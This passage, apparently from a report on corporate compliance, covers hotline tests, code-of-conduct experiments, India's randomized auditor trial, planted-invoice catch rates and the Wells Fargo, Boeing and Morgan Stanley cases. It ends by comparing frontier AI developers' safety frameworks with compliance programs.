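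The test works because Birch can't prepare for it the way a company can tidy up files it knows an inspector will read. Its staff don't know which invoice is fake, so they can be sure of catching it only by checking every one. Planting invoices also avoids the detection problem, because the auditor knows how many fakes there were to find.

### Contacting the hotline

Eugene Soltes, who with Hui Chen had criticized activity measures, tested hotlines by trying to use them. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), he sent four invented concerns about misconduct to nearly 250 randomly chosen large and mid-sized US companies. He usually found the hotline's phone number or web address in the company's code of conduct.

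About one company in five had at least one obstacle that made reporting harder or impossible. Soltes found 12 kinds, including disconnected phone lines, email addresses that bounced and links to the wrong page. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier draft of the study, reports 53 obstacles, 43 of them on websites. The most common was a link to a hotline vendor's general page, where the vendor's staff would tell callers to go back to their own company for the right address.

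Some of the obstacles also prevented reports from being anonymous. At one company, the employee who answered the hotline told Soltes that he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report. Another company's anonymous email hotline accepted messages only from employees' identifiable accounts.

One in five is probably an underestimate. Nineteen companies kept their hotline details behind a login, so Soltes couldn't test them, and he counted them as having no known obstacle. He also left out small companies, which have less money for compliance staff.

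A company with good intentions can end up with a broken hotline, so a broken hotline doesn't prove that a program is cosmetic. Soltes suggests that many hotlines worked at first and then stopped working because nobody maintained them. But a hotline that stays broken for months suggests that nobody at the company has tested it, which takes one phone call. The Justice Department already tells prosecutors to ask whether a company has tested its hotline. Soltes proposed that the FBI call the hotline itself before prosecutors bring charges, because a company can repair it once it knows that prosecutors are interested.

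### What the companies answered

Soltes wrote each concern as a question about what to do next. Companies rarely tell people who report a problem how they dealt with it, so he would have learned little by only reporting misconduct. He sent the questions only through websites and email, because the people answering phones wrote down his words so differently that companies would not have received the same report. He sent the questions in random order over two months and gave each company two weeks to reply.

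The table gives the results from the 2018 draft. Its last two columns exclude automatic acknowledgments.

| Invented concern | Companies | Closed without a reply, or no reply in two weeks | Average days to first reply | Average words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bribery: lending a parking lot to help a city council member | 152 | 9.9% | 5.1 | 116 |
| Accounting: holding back invoices until the next quarter | 161 | 7.5% | 4.1 | 175 |
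| Harassment: a co-worker photographed at a neo-Nazi rally | 164 | 11.6% | 4.2 | 135 |
| Discrimination: losing out at work for not drinking with clients | 161 | 11.2% | 5.3 | 145 |

The published figure for companies that did not respond in time is also about 10%. The differences between the four non-response rates are small enough to be due to chance, but companies answered the accounting and harassment questions about a day sooner than the others. Soltes concluded that critics exaggerate in claiming that companies set up hotlines and then ignore the reports. His results are good evidence against the view that most large companies' hotlines are purely for show.

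The answers were less reassuring. In the bribery question, the council member had influence over zoning decisions that affected the company, and his child attended the school that wanted to borrow the company's parking lot. The writer added that a colleague had suggested hiding the favor by having someone else at the school make the official request. Most companies asked for more information, but 46 gave a definite answer immediately, and 52% of those said yes. One that agreed said lending the lot would make it a good supporter of the community. Another refused because its bribery and lobbying policies specifically prohibited it.

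Companies also disagreed about the invoices. One called the delay a form of financial fraud, another called it cash management, and two referred the writer to human resources. Replies signed by a named person had an estimated 18% probability of treating the matter as serious, compared with 4% for unsigned replies. People may take more care when they sign their names, or companies may assign a named person to cases they already consider serious.

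If Soltes had measured only how fast companies replied, the ones that quickly approved the favor would have looked excellent. A hotline test therefore needs someone to judge the answers. That is harder than checking whether the phone line works, because even experienced compliance officers might disagree about the right answer to a question about a parking lot.

Soltes also tried to predict which hotlines would work badly, but a company's revenue, age, past violations, employee ratings and estimated weakness of financial controls explained very little. Companies with stronger estimated controls were, if anything, more likely to have an obstacle in their hotline. He suggests that their employees may have less reason to use the hotline, so problems with it go unnoticed. Prosecutors could therefore easily be wrong to assume that a well-run company has a working hotline.

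### What happens after the reply

Soltes answered none of the companies' follow-up questions, partly because his university's lawyers worried about liability. So he saw how companies received a concern, but not whether they would have investigated a real one properly.

His own draft includes a case of a hotline problem that a test of whether someone answers the phone could have missed. A forensic audit manager at the security company ADT wrote that its hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year, but that before 2014 nobody adequately investigated the ones that contained enough information to act on. More than seven calls over two years concerned the same scheme to steal company assets. The scheme cost ADT over $100,000, and the manager estimated that the loss might have been only $7,000 if the company had properly investigated the first call.

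Anonymous reports may get the worst treatment. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes research on members of board audit committees, who decide whether to investigate allegations about a company's accounts. These directors found anonymous allegations less credible and often chose not to investigate even very serious ones. They committed significant resources to an identical allegation when the whistleblower gave a name. The gap was especially large when the allegation threatened the directors' own reputations. According to industry figures that Soltes cites, 58% of hotline reports in 2016 were anonymous, so this reluctance could affect most hotline reports.

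This is also relevant to Stubben and Welch's finding that companies whose hotlines received more reports later had fewer lawsuits, because reports can help a company avoid lawsuits only if somebody acts on them.

### Changing the code of conduct

Soltes observed programs without changing them. To find out which version of a program works better, researchers have to give different versions to similar people. In early 2015, a team did this with codes of conduct at a European multinational. They invited 4,659 randomly selected managers, and 1,005 took part.

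The researchers randomly gave each manager one version of a code for a fictitious company, or no code at all. Every version contained the same basic rules. Some added pictures or examples of good behavior, and others added the same for bad behavior. Some had a foreword from top management that either offered guidance and stressed the company's values or threatened sanctions. Others had strict wording that left almost no discretion, or explained how to report misconduct to the compliance officer or an outside lawyer. The managers then read a series of ethical dilemmas based on their real employer's rules and said what they would do.

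Simply having a code made no difference to the managers' answers, but some designs did. Pictures of good behavior worked well, and so did text that offered guidance instead of threatening punishment. Adding a reporting channel to the code did not make managers more willing to report misconduct or improve their other answers. These results may help explain why earlier studies of codes disagreed, since most ignored what the codes looked like.

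Managers who had taken repeated training on specific subjects, such as competition law, also gave better answers than those who had taken general courses. That result is weaker because the researchers did not assign the training. A company may send its most careful managers to more courses, or managers in some jobs may know the rules better.

All of the results are based on what managers said they would do, and they gave up nothing by choosing the honest answer on a screen. They had also read the code minutes earlier, whereas an employee facing a real dilemma may not have opened it for a year. The managers knew they were in a study, because a member of top management had emailed them about it. The experiment is better evidence about which codes people understand and remember than about which codes prevent crime. Companies could measure behavior more directly by giving different versions of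 a code to different branches and then auditing expense claims in each.

### Who pays the auditor

In a much stronger experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how environmental auditors were hired, then measured the auditors' honesty and the firms' pollution (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat's High Court had created the audit system in 1996 because ordinary inspections were not controlling industrial pollution. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured the pollution from its chimneys and drains, and sent a report to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for filing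 a false report.

But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them.

The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they replaced the old arrangement with a new one:

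- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

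The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of those plants, without warning the auditors that they might.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention. The new arrangement reduced the share of such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

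Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying it. This makes it unlikely that the regulator could have fixed the old system by expelling a few dishonest auditors.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. When the researchers surveyed both groups about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants with assigned auditors. The drop was modest but came mainly from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

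Auditors under the new arrangement reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than the other auditors did, even though the plants were becoming cleaner. A regulator who had only the audit reports would have concluded that the plants were becoming dirtier. This is an example of the detection problem in a randomized trial, and the researchers could recognize it only because they had independent measurements.

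The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats his readings. Even if somebody repeats them, an auditor who wants the plant to hire him again still has a reason to be lenient. The researchers found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but that evidence did not come from random assignment.

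Pollution is also easier to check than most corporate crime. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days after the auditor, but there is no equivalent way to remeasure a bribe. The result applies best to work that a second person can redo, such as reviewing a sample of invoices or interviewing employees again. The result is also a reason to worry about corporate monitors in the United States, because companies nominate them.

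### Planting problems

A company can apply the same ideas to its own program by planting problems and having an outsider count how many the program catches. Suppose Cedar, which already audits its distributors, wants to know how well it checks their invoices. Its board hires an outside firm to write 20 fake invoices modeled on real bribery cases, such as a bill for market research with no report attached. The firm submits them on random dates over a year, across all regions. One person in the finance department has a list of the fakes and blocks their payment, and nobody in sales or compliance knows about the test.

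The board also has to decide in advance what counts as a catch. Given what happened at ADT, a clerk's suspicion shouldn't be enough. Cedar might count an invoice as caught only if someone questions it, the compliance manager hears about it, and she opens an inquiry within 30 days.

Cedar's staff catch 14 of the 20, a catch rate of 70%. Because 20 is a small number, luck could have moved that figure a long way in either direction. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

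0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 20) = 0.70 ± 0.20

or about 50% to 90%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 48% to 85%. Either way, Cedar's checks are clearly doing something, but the board can't tell whether they catch half of such invoices or more than four-fifths. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of invoices, so to halve it Cedar would have to plant 80.

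The board should also count how many ordinary invoices staff questioned. If staff questioned 70% of the fakes but only 3% of the ordinary invoices, they can tell the two apart. Questioning 70% of all invoices would also catch about 14 fakes, but it would take no skill and would hold up most of the company's payments.

Even a small test can reveal a large gap in a program. Suppose Alder gives its compliance manager an audit budget but keeps the sales director's order to stay away from the ten largest accounts. An outside firm then plants 20 test invoices in those accounts.

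| Alder's accounts | Planted | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten largest | 8 | 2 |
| All others | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

Alder's overall catch rate is the same as Cedar's, but all six of its misses are in the ten largest accounts. If staff were equally likely to miss any invoice, that would happen by chance only about once in 1,400 tests. A catch rate doesn't measure motives, but a pattern like Alder's would at least help an investigator decide whose emails to read.

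The catch rate also helps the board estimate how much real misconduct the program misses. If Cedar's staff caught seven real bribes in the same year and catch about 70% of all bribes, there were about ten (7/0.70). The ends of the simple interval give a range of about 8 to 14. If a competitor found only four bribes and a similar test showed that it catches 20%, it probably had about 20, even though it would look cleaner than Cedar. The true numbers are probably higher, since real bribes are usually harder to catch than planted ones.

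### When staff expect the test

A badly disguised test can cause a lot of trouble. Compliance Week's *When academic studies and hoax hotline claims go off the rails* describes how, in June 2021, a doctoral student at the National University of Singapore sent companies fabricated anonymous reports of serious misconduct. The hotline vendor NAVEX estimated that 200 to 300 companies received them. A lawyer heard from two clients within hours about identical emails, in which the writer claimed that a senior employee had admitted to insider trading. She alerted other law firms, and soon many were warning their clients about a hoax. One company had its own reason to be suspicious, because the email described a closed-door conversation in an office that had been shut for months during the pandemic.

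The student later told the companies that he had deliberately left out the details they would need to start an investigation. Carrie Penman, NAVEX's chief risk and compliance officer, said this reasoning was backward, because a company that receives a serious but vague allegation may investigate everything. Such an investigation can cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The university ended the study.

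Soltes told Compliance Week that his study was different because he had asked hypothetical questions and accused nobody. He had also written the questions so that companies were unlikely to start a costly investigation without more information. Yet one company, in a reply to his question about invoices quoted in the 2018 draft, mentioned that it had hired an outside forensics expert. A board that tests its own company can avoid most of this expense because someone who knows about the test can step in early.

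Once staff know that tests happen, they may also learn to recognize them. Suppose Cedar's staff recognize half of the planted invoices as tests and catch 90% of those, but catch only 50% of the ones that look real. The measured catch rate is still 70% (half of 90% plus half of 50%), while the rate for real bribes is at best 50%. An employee who sees a genuine bribe may also assume it is a test and leave it for somebody else.

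Expecting a test can also make people do their jobs better. Gujarat's auditors knew that engineers would repeat 20% of their readings, but not which ones, so they had reason to be accurate every time. Cedar could tell its staff that it plants invoices without revealing when, and vary the invoices enough that nobody can pick them out. It should also keep the compliance department from choosing or paying the outside firm. Otherwise the firm would have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old auditors, and could win next year's contract by planting invoices that anyone would catch.

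## Case histories: programs that looked sound and what happened

A test call to a hotline or a planted invoice checks one part of a compliance program, while a case history can show how the whole program worked over years and what managers did with its warnings. Outsiders usually get this information only after a scandal, when investigators read the emails and question the staff.

### A program that employees stopped believing in

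*The Dangers of Decoupling* (MacLean and Behnam, 2010) examines a large US financial services firm that sold life insurance and where deceptive selling had become widespread. The firm had a formal compliance program but kept it separate from its core business, so the program had little influence on how employees sold policies.

Outsiders took the program as a sign that the firm was legitimate, but employees could see how little it mattered and lost faith in it. According to MacLean and Behnam, that loss of faith helped make deceptive selling routine, and the misconduct eventually led outsiders to lose the trust that the program had protected.

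This is worse than the waste and undeserved credit that Krawiec described, because the program may have added to the misconduct by teaching employees that the company didn't mean what it said. An agent who attends a course on honest selling in the morning, then hears her manager praise a colleague who ignores it, sees a contradiction that she wouldn't have seen without the course.

MacLean and Behnam built this theory from a single firm, so they couldn't compare it with a similar firm that had no program. MacLean, Litzky and Holderness later found some support for the theory in *When Organizations Don’t Walk Their Talk*, a survey of 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial industries. Where companies had decoupled their ethics programs, employees were more likely to see the program as illegitimate, to feel that the company had broken its promises to them, to be cynical about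 it, and to behave unethically. The survey can't establish which came first, since people who already distrust their employer may be quicker to notice that its ethics program is hollow.

An inspector at a firm like this would learn more by phoning a random sample of recent customers and asking what they thought they had bought than by reading the sales files, where the customers' signatures would be in order. If several described a savings plan but their files contained life insurance policies, the inspector would have found the deception without interviewing any employees.

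### Wells Fargo: a program that kept finding the same problem

In September 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay regulators $185 million because its branch employees had opened accounts that customers never authorized. There were as many as 2.1 million of these accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The board's independent directors hired the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors published the results in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

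Before the Los Angeles Times wrote about the bank's sales practices in late 2013, an outsider had little chance of noticing the problem. The bank's best-known sales figure was its cross-sell ratio, the average number of products per household, which stood at 6.16 at the end of 2013. Consultants later found that removing the unfunded or possibly unauthorized accounts they had identified never lowered the ratio by more than 0.04.

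Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the bank's branch business, and her finance chief set sales targets that usually rose every year. Executives called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Managers ranked branches, and some phoned their subordinates several times a day for the latest sales figures. Employees who fell behind feared for their jobs. In the 1,341 investigation files that Shearman & Sterling reviewed, employees who had broken the rules often blamed this pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses. One branch manager had opened accounts for family members to meet targets, and five relatives had 81 accounts among them.

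Few managers needed to give an illegal order. Employees accused a district manager of explicitly directing misconduct in only nine of those files. One employee said everyone knew what a manager meant by remarking late in the day that the branch still needed a certain number of accounts. Laufer had predicted this kind of "winking," though he had top management in mind.

#### What the control functions knew

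In August 2004, a manager in the bank's internal investigations group wrote that cases of employees manipulating sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The manager concluded that employees felt they couldn't meet their targets without cheating and feared losing their jobs. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating the targets, and noted that two other banks had dismissed far fewer people after changing their incentive programs. The memo went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and human resources staff, among others. Four months later, a task force sent Tolstedt its own memo, which left out these findings. The bank did not eliminate its sales targets until October 2016.

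Meanwhile, the bank trained employees in sales ethics, monitored accounts for suspicious patterns and fired people it caught. Its internal auditors approved of these efforts. The table compares the auditors' conclusions with figures the bank had, or could have calculated, at the time.

| Year | What internal auditors concluded | What other records showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | Controls on sales conduct were "Effective" | 935 people dismissed or resigned over sales violations |
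| 2012 | Service and quality measures adequately balanced the sales targets in branch pay plans | 1,142 dismissed or resigned; customers put money into fewer than 80% of new accounts, down from about 90% in 2005 |
| 2013 | Detection of sales violations was "Effective"; the branch business had a "Strong" culture | 1,229 dismissed or resigned; allegations peaked in the last quarter |
| 2014 | Culture was still "Strong" | 1,293 dismissed or resigned, or 1,327 by a later count |

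The auditors gave favorable ratings because they saw that the bank was finding violations, investigating them and dismissing the people responsible, and they concluded that the controls worked. They did not try to find out why so many employees were cheating. For the 2012 review of pay plans, they relied mainly on the plan documents and interviewed no bankers.

Senior executives read the same figures even more favorably. About 1% of employees in the branch business were losing their jobs over sales violations each year, and the chief executive, John Stumpf, took this to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only people the bank had caught. If its monitoring caught one offender in five, the share of employees breaking the rules would have been about 5%. Nobody at the bank had estimated the actual share.

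Discipline also stopped low in the hierarchy. From 2011 through 2015, only nine people senior to a branch manager were dismissed or resigned after an investigation into sales misconduct, and none ranked more than two levels above branch manager. A prosecutor who sorted the disciplinary cases by rank, in line with the Justice Department's guidance, would have noticed this quickly.

The people best placed to ask harder questions had little authority. Tolstedt's risk officer reported to her, and the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could try to persuade her but couldn't order her to change anything. In 2012 he asked whether the sales targets led employees to sell products that customers didn't need, and he thought the presentation he got in reply was very poor. Tolstedt told a regional executive to stop discussing the targets with him. By February 2015 even Loughlin thought the branches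 were improving, and the bank had downgraded sales practices from a high risk to a medium one in its risk reports to the board. The Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank three months later.

The board's risk committee then asked how many people the bank had dismissed for sales violations. Staff had put the 1% figure in a draft presentation but deleted it during a conference call. Everyone the investigators interviewed about the call said they could not remember the discussion. The directors instead heard about 230 dismissals from one investigation. They learned the five-year total, about 5,300, from the settlement in September 2016.

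#### The ethics line and the gamed measures

In July 2012 the bank's head of internal investigations warned senior auditors that employee reports to the ethics line were rising, and so were cases of confirmed fraud. The auditors did not follow up, and one recipient said he had assumed the investigator was already doing so. Even a heavily used hotline can't do much for a company that investigates each report separately and doesn't address their cause.

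It is less clear whether the bank punished people for calling. Outside employment lawyers reviewed the files of 885 employees who had either called under their own names and faced corrective action within a year or complained of retaliation in the press. They found that eight raised concerns. When the directors published their findings, Shearman & Sterling had found no pattern of retaliation, but its review was unfinished, and only three of the eleven former employees it wanted to interview had agreed.

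The bank also had some outcome measures, and employees learned to defeat them. It tracked how many new accounts customers funded, so employees moved money into accounts themselves, sometimes from a customer's other account. It surveyed customers by phone, so some employees entered false numbers. One branch manager and her staff removed at least 192 customers' phone numbers this way. Even an honest manager could treat a quality measure as a quota. The head of the Arizona region told a subordinate to stay above the required funding rate of 87.5%, but added a reminder that branches would miss sales by aiming for 100%.

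A better test would have been to ask customers directly whether they had authorized their accounts, using contact details that branch employees couldn't change. Suppose 2% of new accounts were unauthorized and an outside firm reached the owners of 1,000 randomly chosen ones. The firm would expect to find about 20 unauthorized accounts, for an estimated rate of roughly 1% to 3%. That would have been precise enough to show the board that the problem was much larger than a few bad employees. After the scandal, the bank began emailing customers shortly after an account was opened in their name to confirm they had authorized it.

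Wells Fargo's program falls somewhere between cosmetic and sincere. Its investigators seem to have been independent and busy, and executives did dismiss people. In Arlen and Kraakman's terms, the bank spent heavily on policing but refused the one preventive measure its own staff had recommended, lowering sales targets, because that might have reduced sales. Its lawyers also expected the legal costs to be modest, which gave executives little financial reason to reconsider.

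The directors had an interest in how this story was told. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls such investigations only nominally independent and notes that a leading adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors in charge of this one. One of them, Enrique Hernandez, had chaired the risk committee during the scandal. *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (Bloxham, 2017) complains that the directors mostly ignored the board's own central role. They did admit that the board should have centralized risk management earlier, demanded more detailed plans and pushed harder to replace Tolstedt. Tolstedt, who receives much of the blame, followed her lawyer's advice and declined to be interviewed. The figures for dismissals and funding rates are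 therefore more reliable than the division of blame.

### Boeing: a promised program

Wells Fargo's directors investigated the bank's existing compliance program, while prosecutors had to judge whether Boeing had built the program it had promised them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight control system called MCAS pushed their noses down. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration group that decides how much training airline pilots need. The Justice Department's criminal charge quotes a January 2017 email in which a Boeing employee told someone in that group to "Delete MCAS" from a report on the plane. The employee wrote that the system operated far outside normal flying conditions.

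Boeing settled the charge in January 2021 under the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) breaks down the cost as $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the families of people who died, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total. Boeing also promised a compliance program to prevent and detect fraud, and regular progress reports to prosecutors, according to AviationPros' *Justice Department To Prosecute Boeing in 737 Max Crashes*. Prosecutors did not require a monitor, partly because they concluded that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

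For the next three years, outsiders could read Boeing's promise but not its progress reports. On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers had removed the panel at Boeing's factory and put it back without four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the work as required.

In May 2024 prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by "failing to design, implement, and enforce" the compliance program it had promised. MPR News' *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution* (2024) notes that their two-page letter did not mention the panel, so it is unclear whether Boeing's progress reports had already worried prosecutors or the accident made them look more closely. If the accident prompted the finding, three years of self-reporting had failed to reveal the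 problem. Boeing told Quartz it believed it had honored the agreement.

The finding covers several kinds of failure. A company would have broken the promise if it never designed a program, or if it designed a good one but didn't enforce it. The Justice Department later described the breach as a failure to "sufficiently" do these things "throughout its operations," which would also fit a program that worked in some parts of Boeing and never reached others. That wording doesn't establish whether the program was cosmetic or sincere but ineffective.

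In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge, and the Justice Department (2024) set out its factual basis for the breach in an attachment to the plea agreement. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the agreement that December. He objected to a diversity provision in the process for choosing the monitor and to the small role the agreement gave the court in overseeing Boeing's compliance.

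Prosecutors changed course in May 2025 and reached a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing. The company would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $455 million for its compliance, safety and quality programs, and would hire a compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. He wrote that he disagreed with prosecutors that dismissal was in the public interest but lacked the authority to refuse it.

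The case therefore ended without a trial, and no court decided whether Boeing had kept its promise. The case only weakly supports Short and Toffel's finding about promises made under threat, because much more information is public about the accusation than about the program.

Testing the program would have meant comparing what Boeing told regulators with what its own people knew. Before the crashes, an engineer from outside the pilots' team could have checked the training report's description of the flight controls against the plane's current design. After 2021, an outside inspector could have chosen aircraft at random, identified work done on them, and checked whether the factory had recorded it. The agreement concerned fraud, and a missing record isn't necessarily fraud, but a company that doesn't know what its workers did to a plane can't be sure it is telling regulators the truth about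 it.

### Morgan Stanley: a program that earned a declination

In the Morgan Stanley case, prosecutors decided that the bank's compliance program was good enough even though it had failed to prevent a crime. The Justice Department's *Former Morgan Stanley Managing Director Pleads Guilty* (April 2012) explains why they charged Garth Peterson, who ran real estate deals in China for the bank, but not the bank itself.

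Peterson persuaded Morgan Stanley to sell a stake in a Shanghai building to a company that he said belonged to Yongye, a state-owned business. It was really a shell company that Peterson owned with a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese official connected with Yongye. Morgan Stanley sold the stake in 2006 for less than its market value, which gave the three men an immediate paper profit of more than $2.5 million.

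Prosecutors had a strong case against Peterson, who had lied to his employer, Morgan Stanley, to enrich himself and a public official. The bank had fired him in 2008 during an inquiry into a suspicious deal, reported the matter voluntarily and cooperated, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Morgan Stanley Exec Gets 9 Months for Bribery*. Prosecutors could still have considered charging the bank, because it may have benefited from Peterson's friendship with the official. The SEC (2012), the US securities regulator, alleged that the official had steered business to Morgan Stanley's funds.

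Prosecutors gave much of the credit to the bank's compliance program. From 2002 to 2008, the bank trained Peterson on the US law against foreign bribery seven times and reminded him of it at least 35 times. It also held 54 anti-corruption training sessions for employees in Asia.

These are activity measures, and they have the weakness that Chen and Soltes later criticized. The bank gave Peterson a reminder about every ten weeks, and he committed the crime anyway. The numbers helped prosecutors convict him, because he couldn't plausibly claim ignorance after so many reminders, but they don't measure whether the training made any employee less likely to pay a bribe. The table lists the evidence prosecutors cited, along with results they did not publish that would have been better evidence of whether the program worked.

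| Evidence prosecutors cited | A more useful result |
| --- | --- |
| 7 training sessions and at least 35 reminders for Peterson, 54 sessions in Asia | Whether employees questioned more suspicious deals after training |
| Regular monitoring and random audits | How many improper deals they found, and who had proposed them |
| Tests for illicit payments | The share of planted payments that the tests caught |
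| Extensive checks on new business partners | How many partners the bank rejected, and whether it confirmed ownership independently |

The monitoring, audits and payment controls are better evidence than the training figures, since they could have stopped a deal. Peterson's lies are also some evidence that the controls mattered, because dealmakers have less reason to lie when a compliance program is purely cosmetic. He pretended that Yongye owned the shell company, which suggests that the bank would not have approved the sale if he had named the real owners.

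But the controls missed the lie, and an outsider couldn't have predicted that from the bank's policies. The obvious test was to have someone outside Peterson's team confirm who owned the shell company by checking its registration papers and asking Yongye. The bank could also have planted a few buyers with false ownership claims among its proposed deals and counted how many its staff caught.

The published facts fit two accounts of the bank. In one, the bank, like Cedar, had a good program that one determined employee evaded. In the other, which is Laufer's, the program mainly helped the bank shift the blame to one employee. Prosecutors had access to unpublished evidence and may have had good reason to prefer the first account. The public can't check, because a declination ends the case without any court hearing evidence about the program.

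A Houston lawyer told Compliance Week that the department had never before declined to pursue a company whose employee had violated the foreign bribery law. An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, argued that the facts were unusually clear-cut and that the decision would have little effect on other cases. Peterson was sentenced to nine months in prison, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, though prosecutors had asked for 57 months.

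Wells Fargo could have produced a list much like Morgan Stanley's. It had ethics training, monitoring and an ethics line, it had dismissed thousands of employees, and its auditors had rated the controls "Effective." The clearest difference between the banks is how the misconduct related to the business. Peterson had to deceive Morgan Stanley about a sale that cost it money. Wells Fargo employees were trying to meet targets the bank had set, and for years the bank fired employees rather than change the targets.

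### What scandals can and can't teach

Case histories show how a gap opens between policy and practice. In these cases, a figure disappeared from a presentation during a phone call, and employees changed phone numbers to avoid a customer survey. The statistics on codes and hotlines could not have captured such details, which an inspector can use to decide where to look at another company.

These case histories don't show how common such gaps are. Investigators choose companies where something has gone badly wrong, and a program that prevents misconduct gives them nothing to investigate. Even Morgan Stanley's program, which prosecutors praised, became known only because an employee got around it. Prosecutors would have had no case to announce if a second dealmaker had considered the same fraud but dropped the idea because he expected an audit.

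The same selection makes causes hard to identify. Suppose a researcher studies 20 banking scandals and finds unreachable sales targets in 15 of them. Before blaming the targets, the researcher needs to check banks that had no scandal. If three-quarters of those banks also had unreachable targets, the targets don't help predict which bank will have the next scandal.

Wells Fargo's records partly avoid this problem because they cover regions and years with different amounts of pressure. Allegations rose as the targets became harder to meet, and California and Arizona, where some managers pushed hardest, had many of the suspicious accounts. Allegations fell after 2013, when the bank began easing its targets. But newspapers and executives were also paying more attention by then, and the bank had paused its proactive monitoring for a time, so the decline can't be credited to the easier targets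 alone.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Anyone who reads the 2004 memo today knows it was right. Before 2014, the Wells Fargo board received quarterly reports that typically listed 20 to 40 major risks, most of which never became national scandals. To judge whether the memo's readers were negligent, one would need to know how many equally confident memos they received about problems that never became serious.

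To get a fairer sample, investigators would have to pick companies at random and examine them as thoroughly as Shearman & Sterling examined Wells Fargo, which involved searching 35 million documents. Few companies would agree to that if nobody had accused them of wrongdoing.

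## What AI developers gain from having a safety program

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have safety programs that share many parts with a compliance program, including a written policy, staff who apply it and directors who oversee them. If a developer commits an ordinary crime such as fraud, prosecutors can give it credit for its compliance program, as they can with any other company. But a safety program mostly addresses harm that a model might do, and a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law. The benefits a developer gets from its safety program therefore depend on newer laws and promises.

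### The parts of a safety program

The central document of a safety program is the safety framework, the developer's written policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks as of December 2025.

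Most frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI then has to put safeguards in place before it releases the model. At the next level, "Critical," it also needs safeguards during development.

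A safety team runs the tests and advises management on the results. With each new model, the developer usually publishes a summary in a document called a system card. The board or one of its committees oversees the work, and at Anthropic a separate trust chooses some of the directors.

The table compares these parts with the seven requirements of the sentencing guidelines. The last column is a judgment based on METR's list of common elements and the laws described below, and some developers do better than described there.

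| Compliance program | Counterpart at a frontier developer | What is often missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Standards and procedures | Safety framework | An outside standard for what counts as dangerous |
| 2. Board oversight and a manager with authority | Board committee, safety team | Evidence that the team can delay a release |
| 3. Keeping known offenders out of authority | No usual counterpart | The whole requirement |
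| 4. Training | No usual counterpart | The whole requirement |
| 5. Monitoring, audits and safe reporting | Tests of each model | An independent audit, and protected reporting where no law requires it |
| 6. Incentives and discipline | Little | Consequences for someone who skips a test |
| 7. Response and repair | Incident reports, revisions of the framework | An outside check that the repair worked |

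Some of the gaps make sense, because a compliance program is for monitoring employees and a safety framework is mostly for monitoring a model. But people still decide how long to test the model and whether to believe the results. A manager who cuts a test short to meet a launch date is much like a salesperson who ignores the bribery policy to meet a target. Unless they are disciplined for it, neither has much personal reason to stop.

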